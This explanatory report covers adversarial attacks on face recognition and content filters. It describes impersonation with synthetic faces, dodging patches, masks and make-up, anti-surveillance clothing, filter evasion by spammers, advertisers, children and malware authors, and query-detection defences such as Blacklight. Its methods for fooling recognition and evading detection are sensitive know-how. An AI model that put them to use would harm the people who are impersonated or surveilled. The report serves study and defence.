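Face recognition takes several steps, and an attack on one may not affect the others. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*. First, a detection model searches the picture for faces and draws a box around each. Another model then turns the face in the box into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with stored ones. Verification is a single comparison, such as checking that the person holding a phone is its owner. Identification compares the face with every face in a database to find out whose it is. Many systems add a liveness check, which uses blinking, skin texture or depth to tell a real person from a photograph or a mask.

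Surveillance cameras often also run a person detector, which looks for whole bodies and may ignore faces. Estimating age from a face is a separate task that uses no stored picture, and drawn-on stubble can distort the estimate.

### Embeddings and thresholds

Researchers call the list of numbers an embedding. In current models it has 128 to 1,024 entries, scaled so that the list, treated as a vector, has length 1. Each face is therefore a point on the surface of a sphere. Training moves photographs of the same person closer together and photographs of different people farther apart.

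To compare two faces, the system multiplies the matching entries of their embeddings and adds up the results to get the cosine similarity. If embeddings had only two entries, the faces (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0. The system reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. According to *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), many systems allow an angle of at most 70 degrees between two embeddings for a match, which means a similarity of at least 0.34.

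Someone who wants to avoid a match, which researchers call dodging, must lower the similarity to his own stored photograph below the threshold. He can move his embedding in many directions to do this, because most of the sphere is far from any one face. An impersonator must raise his similarity to one particular person above the threshold, which means reaching a small region around that person's embedding. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder.

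Identification adds the risk of matching a stranger to someone on a watch list. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 police test in London in which the system wrongly flagged an estimated 0.017% of people when the watch list had 10,000 names and 0.002% when it had 1,000. Among 100,000 passers-by, that would mean 17 false alerts with the longer list and two with the shorter one. The system found 89% of the listed people it was supposed to find. That figure can't be compared directly with the results of a 2018 British police trial, in which only eight of 42 matches were correct, because the trial result is the share of alerts that were right.

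### Attacks on picture files

An attacker who can edit the image file can block face recognition by preventing the face from being detected. Best Practice AI describes a University of Toronto attack in which a neural network learned to make small changes, for example at the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, that stopped a face detector from finding the face.

Attacks on face recognition can use the label-only searches described earlier. The attacker starts from a picture of the person he wants to impersonate or, for dodging, from any picture that doesn't match his own face. Dong and colleagues attacked face recognition with a decision-based search in 2019. According to Kim and colleagues, the attack worked on Tencent's commercial service but needed a huge number of queries, each of which depended on the answers to earlier ones.

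Kim's group avoided the search. They computed a synthetic face rather than slightly altering an existing photograph. The system matches this face to the target, even though it looks like a different person, for example one of another gender.

They start from the idea that faces with a common attribute, such as being male, occupy a lower-dimensional part of the sphere. If that part has k dimensions and the full embedding has d, the squared similarity between a randomly placed target and the nearest point in that part averages k/d. With d = 512 and k = 100, the typical similarity is √(100/512), or 0.44, which is above the threshold of 0.34. A male-looking face can therefore lie close enough to a woman's embedding to pass as her. To reach a threshold τ, an impersonator needs a part with at least dτ² dimensions, which is 60 for τ = 0.34 and 128 for τ = 0.5.

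The attacker can't see the embeddings inside a commercial service, but he can use the scores it returns. He uses his own face model to prepare 100 reference faces with the chosen attribute and has the service compare the target's photograph with each. He then mixes his own embeddings of the reference faces according to the scores, and an inverse model turns the mixed embedding into a picture of the final face.

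The reference faces resemble one another, so mixing them in proportion to their raw scores counts shared features more than once. Suppose two reference faces have a similarity of 0.8 and the target is identical to the first. The scores are 1 and 0.8, so the mixture includes much of the second face when it should include none. A correction step uses the similarities among the reference faces to find the proper weights, which here are 1 and 0.

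Kim and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's CompareFaces, which returns a confidence score for a pair of faces. The target photographs came from LFW, a standard collection of faces, and FairFace, a collection balanced by ethnicity. A generated face counted as a success only if it matched the target and Amazon's software assigned it the intended gender. The table gives the results for the better of two inverse models. Amazon sets the default threshold at 0.8 and recommends 0.99 for law enforcement.

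| Target photographs and generated gender | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.99 | At 0.8, no correction | At 0.99, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, male | 91.45% | 5.95% | 71.75% | 1.49% |
| LFW, female | 86.46% | 4.51% | 60.19% | 0.82% |
| FairFace, male | 93.87% | 13.70% | 69.33% | 0.41% |
| FairFace, female | 91.00% | 12.33% | 57.93% | 0.78% |

The stricter threshold stops most of these faces, but the attack still succeeds on 13.70% of targets, about one in seven. The success rate depends heavily on the inverse model and the face images used. With the other inverse model, it never exceeded 3.27% at 0.99. In a separate test on celebrity photographs, which also used reference faces grouped by race, it ranged from 8.6% to 41.0%. On LFW, generating male faces without queries worked 7.06% of the time at 0.99, slightly better than with queries, but on FairFace the attack without queries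 failed almost completely.

The researchers describe their attack as a single query of 100 images, but the correction step also needs a score for every pair of reference faces, up to 10,000 in all. The attacker can collect these scores beforehand and reuse them for every target, but also needs labelled photographs, a face model with a matching inverse model, and a service that returns scores. A service that answered only "match" or "no match" would block this version of the attack. But the attacker fixes all the queries in advance, so they don't form the step-by-step sequence that a stateful defence is designed to detect.

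The researchers also generated faces from their own selfies, used them as profile pictures on Tinder, Bumble and Badoo, and received verification badges after passing each app's live check. A liveness check can't prevent this, because a real person was in front of the camera. The failure was in the comparison between that person and the profile picture. (Fraudsters can also replace the camera feed, which is a different attack.)

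### Why a real face is harder to alter

Physical attacks use bold patterns on a small area because a change of a few brightness steps would disappear when the attacker appears in front of a camera. The angle, distance and lighting change from frame to frame, a printer doesn't reproduce every colour exactly, and skin stretches.

The standard way to design such a pattern is to optimise it over many simulated conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose the match threshold is 0.34. A pattern that lowers the wearer's similarity to 0.10 from the front but only to 0.60 at an angle fails when he turns his head. A pattern that lowers it to 0.30 in both positions is less effective from the front but still works when he turns. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, point out that the method works better for flat stickers than for faces,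 which are curved and move.

Eyeglass frames partly avoid the problem because they are rigid and always sit in the same place. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed bright, random-looking patterns on frames to impersonate other people. Petrelli and colleagues note that these tests kept the person and the camera in fixed positions under perfect lighting. Small samples are another weakness of this research. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of physical attacks tested on people, lists an eyewear study with five participants.

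### Patches, masks and make-up

In 2025, Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a grey forehead patch for dodging. They started with a blank patch. In each round, they tried adding each of about 32 random soft-edged spots and kept the one that most reduced the wearer's similarity to his own photographs. The search took about 10,000 queries, all to a surrogate, the recognition model ArcFace, so no service could ban them.

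When the researchers added the patch digitally to LFW photographs, 80.7% of pairs fell below the threshold on ArcFace and 86.4% on FaceNet, which was not used in the search. With a piece of someone else's forehead in the same position, the figures were 5.7% and 68.2%. The computed pattern therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect on ArcFace, but most of the effect on FaceNet occurred without it.

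Ten people then wore printed patches while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper gives no figures for the same people without a patch, so it is hard to tell how many of these errors the pattern caused. The effect would also depend on how a surveillance system combines frames. If ArcFace fails in 65% of frames, and the failures are independent, it still has a 98.7% chance of identifying the wearer in at least one of ten frames. The real chance would be lower because neighbouring frames are usually similar. Even so, a system that raises an alarm after one good match is much harder to dodge than one that takes a majority vote.

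People wearing Zolfi's (2021) fabric masks with a computed pattern in a corridor evaded recognition more than 96% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *New adversarial mask designs evade facial recognition systems*. Petrelli's group asked product designers how they would avoid recognition, then tried 50 of the ideas on open-source software. The 19 that worked all hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose in some way. Most of the make-up failed, and so did masks without a computed pattern, because they left those areas visible.

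Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised make-up patterns to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person. They used only stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint, and adjusted the width, angle and colours. They then had an image generator draw the patterns on faces and tested ten recognition models on the images. The best pattern reduced average accuracy to 26.2%. But when the researchers painted it on 20 real people, average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 99.5% for clean faces and 94.9% for a random pattern.

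Models varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell to 48.7% and 55.3% on two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on the three transformer models. Since FaceNet also did badly in the patch experiment, a success against it alone is weak evidence about other systems. The photographs were deliberately good and evenly lit, which favoured the models. Several participants said the make-up stopped Face ID from unlocking their phones. The researchers suspect that Apple sets a strict threshold, which would make dodging easier but wouldn't help anyone unlock someone else's phone.

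A disguise can also lead face recognition software to identify the wrong person, which in a police search may implicate someone who was never there. In Petrelli's main experiment, with 39 participants and 54 software configurations, one bearded man was the most frequent wrong match for white participants. The software misidentified them as him 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times across ten disguise conditions, or roughly 95 times per condition.

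### Clothing sold in 2026

Most of the new anti-surveillance clothing does not aim at face recognition, despite much of the publicity.

- **noRecognition**, by the security specialist Bill Swearingen, aims at person detection. He claims more than 31 million tests against eleven detection systems, according to rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*. In its first public test, he drove a patterned car past a surveillance camera and, as TechSpot reports, declared the pattern effective.
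- **Digital Camouflage**, a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, also aims at person detection. He tested it on the open-source detector YOLO, according to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026). The journalist Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, watched a demonstration.
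- **Cap_able** knitwear aims at person detection too. The company says that versions of YOLO have labelled its wearers as animals or small figures.
- **Faception** clothing has fake faces scattered over the fabric, so it gives a face detector decoys.
- **Urban Ghost**, an experimental coat, has infrared lights around the hood that are meant to dazzle night-vision cameras. It aims at the sensor, before any model runs.

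Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, which describes the last three, also cites a researcher who said in July 2026 that such products had not been independently tested in the real world. The makers ran the August and September demonstrations themselves, so those were not independent tests.

The closest thing to an outside test of any of these brands came in 2023, when NtechLab, which sells the recognition technology the clothes are supposed to defeat, found every face in Cap_able's own promotional video, as Biometric Update reported. The result shows that the clothes left the faces exposed, but it doesn't contradict Cap_able's claim, which is about person detection. A shirt that defeats a person detector protects its wearer from face recognition only if the system looks for faces solely inside the bodies it has already found.

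Printed faces may also be easy to filter out. Border authorities worry about people using a face on a T-shirt to deceive recognition systems. Researchers proposed checking each detected face's position against that of the detected body, and Biometric Update reports that this caught every attack in their test collection. The same check could discard Faception's decoys, which are on the wearer's chest and sleeves, though the researchers didn't test those clothes.

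Journalists have tested one product, Zenni's infrared-reflecting lenses. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* recounts that they found the lenses stop Face ID from unlocking an iPhone, but an ordinary daylight photograph of the wearer remains searchable.

### Faces that change only for people

In a 2026 demonstration, the security company Kaspersky used generative AI to make people in portraits look much older or younger. Curierul Național, a Romanian newspaper, reports that many of the results looked like different people to human observers, but face recognition software matched the altered portraits to the originals in all ten cases.

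Nobody had optimised these changes against the software, and tools for ageing a face normally try to preserve the person's identity. The published account also gives no threshold or false-match rate, and a lenient enough threshold would match almost anyone. So the test doesn't show that recognition resists perturbation attacks. It does suggest that a system may still match someone who looks very different to other people. Kim's generated faces also exploited this difference between how people and systems compare faces.

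### Can altered photographs protect people?

Two research tools, Fawkes from 2020 and LowKey from 2021, use perturbations for privacy. Before posting a photograph, the user runs it through the tool, which makes small changes that move its embedding away from the user's real one. If a company adds the photograph to its database, a later street photograph of the user should not match it. This is technically a dodging attack, although the user may only want to avoid being searchable. The same tool could help someone hide from a stalker or from a lawful investigation.

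In 2022, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replied that whoever runs the recogniser has the advantage. Once a company has copied a published photograph, the copy can't be changed, but the company can process it again with a better model. The protection fails if even one model used during the time the photograph matters can recognise the face. If each new model had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the protection would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of surviving ten models. A company can also run the tool on its own photographs and train a model on the results.

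The argument is convincing because the altered photograph must still look like the user to friends, and a future model may learn to use the information that lets them recognise the face. A single unaltered photograph in the database can also undo the protection, since the company can match against that one instead.

Petrelli's group tested videos, not altered photographs, but their results show how changing the model can affect performance. They ran the same recordings of 22 white participants through software available in December 2022 and again through newer models in 2024. Each figure below comes from the configuration that did best on that disguise.

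| Disguise | Identified by 2022 software | Identified by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% |
| Hat shining white light on the face | 55% | 45% |

A real operator would have to choose one configuration in advance and would search among more than 39 people, so these rates are optimistic. But most of the disguises lost much of their effect without anyone designing a model to defeat them. The illuminated hat was the exception, perhaps because strong light erases details that a better model would need.

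The argument is weaker when the operator keeps nothing. If a camera checks passers-by against a watch list and then deletes the footage, a disguise has to work only once, against the current model, and the wearer can choose another for the next day. The argument also doesn't apply to an impersonator who needs only one decision, such as a verification badge, unless the service later checks the picture again. A few months of protection can also be useful to someone who fears harassment after a particular event. If a photograph omits the face or covers it completely, retraining can't recover details that the picture never contained.

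Clothing is in between, because a buyer can stop wearing a pattern but can't update it. Fast Company Middle East reports that noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. But the patterns are no longer secret once customers wear them in front of cameras that store footage.

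## What do attackers do outside the laboratory?

Researchers usually test perturbation attacks by taking a picture and searching for a change to it within a fixed limit. Few people who profit from evading a filter have to work that way. A spammer can write a different message, and someone advertising pornography can use a different picture or cover part of the original with a sticker. Researchers have therefore argued for years about whether their attacks resemble real ones.

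### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by the limits on what they can submit:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker must start from a given input, and nobody may be able to see the change.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** he must start from a given input but may change it visibly. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
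- **Non-suspicious input:** he may submit anything that looks genuine to a person, such as a disguise that a security guard wouldn't notice.
- **Content-constrained input:** he may submit anything that does a certain job, such as an email that advertises a product or a program that steals passwords.
- **Unconstrained input:** he may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone in private.

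They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. A subtle change might keep an attacker undetected for longer, but an obvious one would usually still work. Privacy tools that alter portraits come closer to needing small changes, since users want to look good in their photographs, but even those users could accept a visible difference.

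Gilmer's group also asked whether an attacker would bother with a perturbation. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, which many papers warn could happen, and it works in any light. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. If a filter misses 2% of forbidden pictures, someone who submits 100 can expect about two to get through.

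The researchers tested what a limit on perturbation size leaves out by attacking the best available defence for handwritten digit recognition, which had withstood many attacks within an L-infinity limit of 0.3. They ignored the limit and changed only the background, so people could still read the digits, but the defended model misclassified every image. Drawing a random line across the image also worked well, taking a median of six queries and requiring no knowledge of the model.

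### Phishing pages and a spam filter

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company that used a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts.

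Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. A page that gets past the detector must also fool its visitors. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector (*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, 2023). Some pages deceived most participants, while others were easy to recognise.

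A 2021 contest gave similar results. Participants had to get phishing pages past detectors they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

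Real filters also have more parts than the models in most experiments. Facebook's spam system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks at scale, including repeated queries, so few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond immediately. If each verdict took an hour, a RayS search of 328 queries run one at a time would last almost two weeks. The attacker still wouldn't know which layer had blocked him.

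Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares machine learning security to cryptography, where academics break ciphers but real intruders mostly exploit the ordinary software around them. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), network intrusion detectors are especially hard to attack because outsiders normally can't query them and the features of network traffic constrain one another.

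### Why study the worst case?

Testing a filter with an optimised attack can be useful even if no criminal uses one, because a filter that withstands the best possible change within a limit also withstands every guess within that limit. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argued in a dissenting note to their paper that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. Errors found by following a gradient often meet all three conditions.

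Gilmer's digit experiment shows the limit of this reply, because "worst case" means only the worst change that the rules allow. Published attacks also tend to find effective changes without proving that they are the worst, so surviving these attacks doesn't guarantee that a system would survive every allowed change.

Whether a defense is worth using also depends on how common attackers are. Gilmer and colleagues cite a defended image model that made more mistakes than an ordinary one on normal inputs and fewer on attacked inputs. It was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the tested method. For example, a model that loses 2 percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains 26 on attacked ones breaks even at 2/(2 + 26), or 7.1%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a service that screens for child abuse material would not.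 *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly concludes that many of these threats are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify a robust model, though some applications do need one.

The phrase "don't compute gradients" also rules out fewer attacks than it seems to. Score-based and decision-based searches don't need gradients from the target, and the spammer's method from 2004 was already a query search. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Their evidence is good for phishing in 2022, but attacks have become easier since then. People who could never have designed a 20-query search can now run one from a published program.

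### Disguised pornography on Chinese social media

The most direct field evidence on images comes from Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*. Between March and August 2018, they collected about 4.04 million pictures from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, Chinese platforms that prohibit pornography, to look for sexual pictures that carried an advertisement and had been altered to evade detection.

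Such pictures are hard to find because they are designed to get past the usual detectors. The researchers used two things the advertisers couldn't hide completely, the contact details and the sexual content. Their program kept pictures containing text or a QR code, located the people in them, and checked the region around each person separately for explicit content. It then submitted the suspicious pictures to four widely used detectors, including Google's, and kept those that got past at least one. On 500 pictures labelled by hand, 91% of the program's detections were correct, and it found 85% of the disguised advertisements.

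It identified 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930. Some used several techniques, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Technique | Share of disguised pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Of the pictures in the study, 35.6% got past all four detectors. This isn't an attack success rate, because the study excluded any picture that every detector caught. The total also omits the advertisers' failed attempts and the attempts that platforms had removed before the researchers arrived.

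The researchers then used a program to search for nearly invisible perturbations in the pictures that had evaded all four detectors, and found none. To test the program, they made 200 such pictures with a white-box attack on Yahoo's detector, one of the four. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, but the program caught 196. The advertisers therefore probably weren't using this kind of attack, at least not against the common detectors. An attack designed against the researchers' program could have escaped notice, but the advertisers had no reason to design one.

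The advertisers seem to have relied on volume. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures, 1,238 of them versions of the same image with different disguises. One picture appeared 4,171 times across 251 accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The advertisers had taken over some of the accounts from ordinary users, so they would lose less when those accounts were banned.

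These results may not apply elsewhere. In a smaller search of 80,000 pictures on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found only six disguised advertisements. The researchers suggest that strict censorship in China gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### How children get past age checks

Children in the UK also seem to prefer simple methods. *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British child-safety organisation Internet Matters, is based partly on an online survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September and October 2025. Of the children, 46% thought age checks were easy to bypass, 17% thought they were difficult, and 32% said they had bypassed one in the past two months.

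| Method | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Entering a false birthdate | 13% |
| Using someone else's login | 9% |
| Using someone else's device | 8% |
| Using a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7% |
| Using someone else's ID | 6% |
| Using a random photo to pass a facial age check | 3% |

None of these is a perturbation attack. Even the random photo replaces the child's face instead of altering it. The survey also counted checks that only ask for a birthdate, so the 32% is weak evidence of how well facial age estimation works. Children answered after their parents had completed their part of the survey, and some may not have admitted what they had done.

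In a widely reported account, a mother in one of the focus groups said that her 12-year-old son drew on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil and the platform accepted him as 15 (Euronews, 2026). *Response to Internet Matters report*, by AVPA, a trade association for age-check providers, says that reports of drawn-on facial hair came only from the focus groups, which included 23 children and 21 parents. The method evidently works sometimes, but nobody knows how often children use it. AVPA attributes such age-check failures to poor implementation. Another 12-year-old in the focus groups said that a system had judged him to be 15 when he wore no disguise.

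### Malware has to keep working

Changing a few bytes of a program, unlike changing a few pixels of a picture, may stop it from running, so a malware author can't simply follow the gradient. He has to restrict the search to changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as adding data it never uses, and then run the result to check that it still works.

Suppose a detector adds 3 points for code that encrypts files, subtracts 0.5 for each piece of text common in harmless software, and blocks anything above 1. Removing the encryption would lower the score most, but ransomware needs it to lock the victim's files. The attacker can instead add five pieces of harmless text, which lowers the score to 0.5. Researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus software with this kind of addition.

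Malware authors have to keep their programs working, but they can still rewrite the whole file. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sophisticated malware already encrypts its main code and varies the part that decrypts it. A test that allows only a few changes to a fixed file may therefore underestimate what attackers can do.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined Gmail, where a model identifies a file's type and sends it to a suitable malware detector. Google has published this model, so the researchers could compute gradients on it. Changing 13 bytes made it misidentify 90% of malware samples, which could then go to the wrong detector. After the researchers helped Google strengthen the model, changing 50 bytes worked only 20% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may not use gradients,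 but suggest that attackers could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

Phishing pages have a similar constraint, since they must still look right to a visitor. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can't recognize (yet)*, exploited the fact that a detector checks a page at one moment while a visitor stays longer. By making parts of the page appear later, they reduced the detection rate of the visual detectors they tested from 100% to 0%.

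### Incidents and exercises

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE labels each case study as either an incident, in which someone attacked a system for real, or an exercise, in which researchers were testing one.

| Case | ATLAS label | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's email filter | Exercise | Perturbation, using a surrogate |
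| Cylance's antivirus software | Exercise | Perturbation |
| Palo Alto Networks' detector for malware traffic | Exercise | Perturbation |
| Altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal | Incident | Poisoning |
| Face verification for a Chinese tax system | Incident | False camera feed |

In the 2019 Proofpoint case, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that the company's filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. They trained a surrogate model on these scores and used it to find which words raised or lowered a score, so they could write emails that the real filter would rate more favourably. Although Proofpoint did not sell a scoring service, the headers in effect gave outsiders the scores they needed for a score-based attack.

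The Chinese tax case caused far more damage. According to ATLAS, two people bought personal data and photographs of faces, turned the photographs into videos of moving faces, and used modified phones to send the videos to a verification system in place of the camera's picture. They then issued fake invoices through a shell company and collected about $77 million.

The fraudsters gave the face-matching model a video of the person they claimed to be, and it correctly found a match. This was not a perturbation attack, because the model made no mistake. The system failed because it accepted the video as live camera footage. Making the matching model more resistant to small changes wouldn't have helped, but checking the phone and its camera feed might have.

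### Why the records miss successful attacks

A successful evasion doesn't trigger an alert. Suppose people upload 1,000 altered pictures and 300 get past the filter. If users report a tenth of those, the platform knows of 700 failed attempts and 30 successful ones. It would estimate the attackers' success rate at about 4%, when the real figure is 30%.

Public records miss even more, because companies have little reason to publish their failures and a finished picture or program rarely shows how its maker found the change. The phishing study would also have missed any page that the detector confidently accepted, because it examined pages about which the detector was uncertain. Its sample might have included a page produced by a search that stops just across the decision boundary, although the researchers could have had trouble recognising it.

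The lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks. Yuan and colleagues' search is stronger evidence because they looked for such attacks directly and tested whether they could find them. However, it covers only one kind of advertising on two platforms in 2018.

### Is it hacking?

Siva Kumar and colleagues classed perturbation as an attack that needs no unauthorised access, but it is less clear whether it is a crime under American law. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A separate provision covers intentionally causing damage by sending information or code, and damage includes impairing the integrity of a system or its data.

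In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues at the University of Washington argue that lawmakers wrote hacking laws with break-ins in mind, so it is unclear how those laws apply to someone who fools a model without breaking in. If the laws don't cover such attacks, some harmful conduct may go unpunished and companies may have less reason to protect their models. If they cover them too broadly, they may deter the researchers who find the weaknesses.

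The Supreme Court narrowed the access provision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law concerns which parts of a computer people may enter, not their reasons for entering them. By that reasoning, someone who submits an altered picture through an ordinary upload form probably doesn't violate the access provision. The argument is weaker if the service has banned them and they return under another name.

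The court didn't decide whether a misleading input can count as damage. Its ruling also doesn't protect attackers from other laws, such as those against fraud, harassment or distributing malware, which may fit their conduct better.

Researchers face a further difficulty because many services' terms forbid automated queries, false accounts or reverse engineering. The Court left open whether contracts and policies can limit access, as well as technical barriers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court had already found that researchers who planned to test job websites with false profiles would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research.

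That policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. Researchers can reduce the risk by getting permission, testing through their own paid accounts or attacking a copy on their own computer, although a licence may forbid that too. Other laws restrict the material they can use in tests. Researchers can't freely collect child abuse images to test a detector, which is one reason the attack on Apple's NeuralHash used photographs of dogs.

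## Can a service detect the search while it is under way?

A service that notices a search early can stop it before the attacker has a picture that works, even if the filter is easy to fool. Most queries in a search are slight variations of one picture, and ordinary users seldom send many such variations. A stateful defence therefore stores a short description of every query and compares each new query's description with the stored ones. If a new query is too similar to an earlier one, the service rejects it or bans the account.

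### One history per account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence of this kind against query searches. It handles each query as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the picture into 256 numbers.
2. The defence finds the 50 nearest encodings among the same account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
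3. If the average is below a threshold, the defence reports an attack.
4. The service clears the account's history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.

Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but an attacker could defeat it by shifting or rotating the picture slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to minimise

(distance between two versions of one picture)² + max(0, 10 − (distance between two different pictures)²).

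Two versions of a dog photograph at a distance of 0.5 add 0.25 to this total. Photographs of a dog and a ship add 6 at a distance of 2 and nothing beyond about 3.2. Training thus pulls versions of the same picture together and pushes different pictures apart.

The researchers chose the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. Real accounts upload less varied pictures. For example, a wedding photographer who uploads 60 shots of the same couple looks more like an attacker than someone sending CIFAR-10 pictures in random order does.

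In the tests, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the label-only version of NES needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. The attacks still succeeded every time, because the test let the attacker continue from a new account after each ban, but the defence meant that producing one altered picture took hundreds of accounts.

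Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence. These attacks alter each query, for example by changing its brightness, aiming to keep the classifier's answer the same while preventing the detector from matching the query to earlier ones. The most effective version used a neural network trained to alter images in this way. It succeeded on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections on average. A detector that compared raw pixels instead of using the encoder caught it only 12 times.

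An attacker who knew exactly when he was about to be caught could instead wait for the service to delete his old queries. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take about 13 months.

### One history for everyone

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) objected that accounts are too cheap for tracking queries by account to work. In its example, an attacker who switched accounts after each ban got answers to 322 of his 328 queries and finished the search. He could also avoid bans by leaving each account before its fiftieth query. Keeping all users' queries in one history would prevent this, but Chen's method would then be too slow. With a million stored pictures, checking a new one took about 240 times as long as classifying it.

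Blacklight replaces the encoder with a fingerprint that a computer can look up almost instantly. It first adds a secret random number, the salt, to every colour value and sorts the results into coarse bins:

bin = ⌊((value + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋.

With a salt of 90, values of 120 and 124 both fall into bin 4, so the difference between them disappears. Blacklight then slides a window of 20 values along the picture, or 50 for large photographs, and computes a cryptographic hash of each window. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such windows. The 50 highest hashes become the picture's fingerprint, and if more than 25 of them match those in the fingerprint of any earlier query from any account, Blacklight rejects the new query.

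Blacklight detects near-identical pictures, whereas Chen's encoder is meant to recognise the same subject after visible changes. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by one brightness step, about one in 50 crosses into another bin. A window of 20 values then stays the same with a probability of 0.98^20, or 67%, so about 33 of the 50 hashes match and Blacklight rejects the picture. If every value moves by four steps, the probability falls to 0.92^20, or 19%, so only about nine hashes match and the picture gets through. These estimates assume that values are evenly spread, which is only roughly true of real pictures.

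Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four collections of images. It detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries, though the Boundary Attack took up to 42 on average. On ImageNet, it flagged 95.1% to 99.6% of all attack queries. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries and gets answers to 2% of them has 200 answers to work with. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

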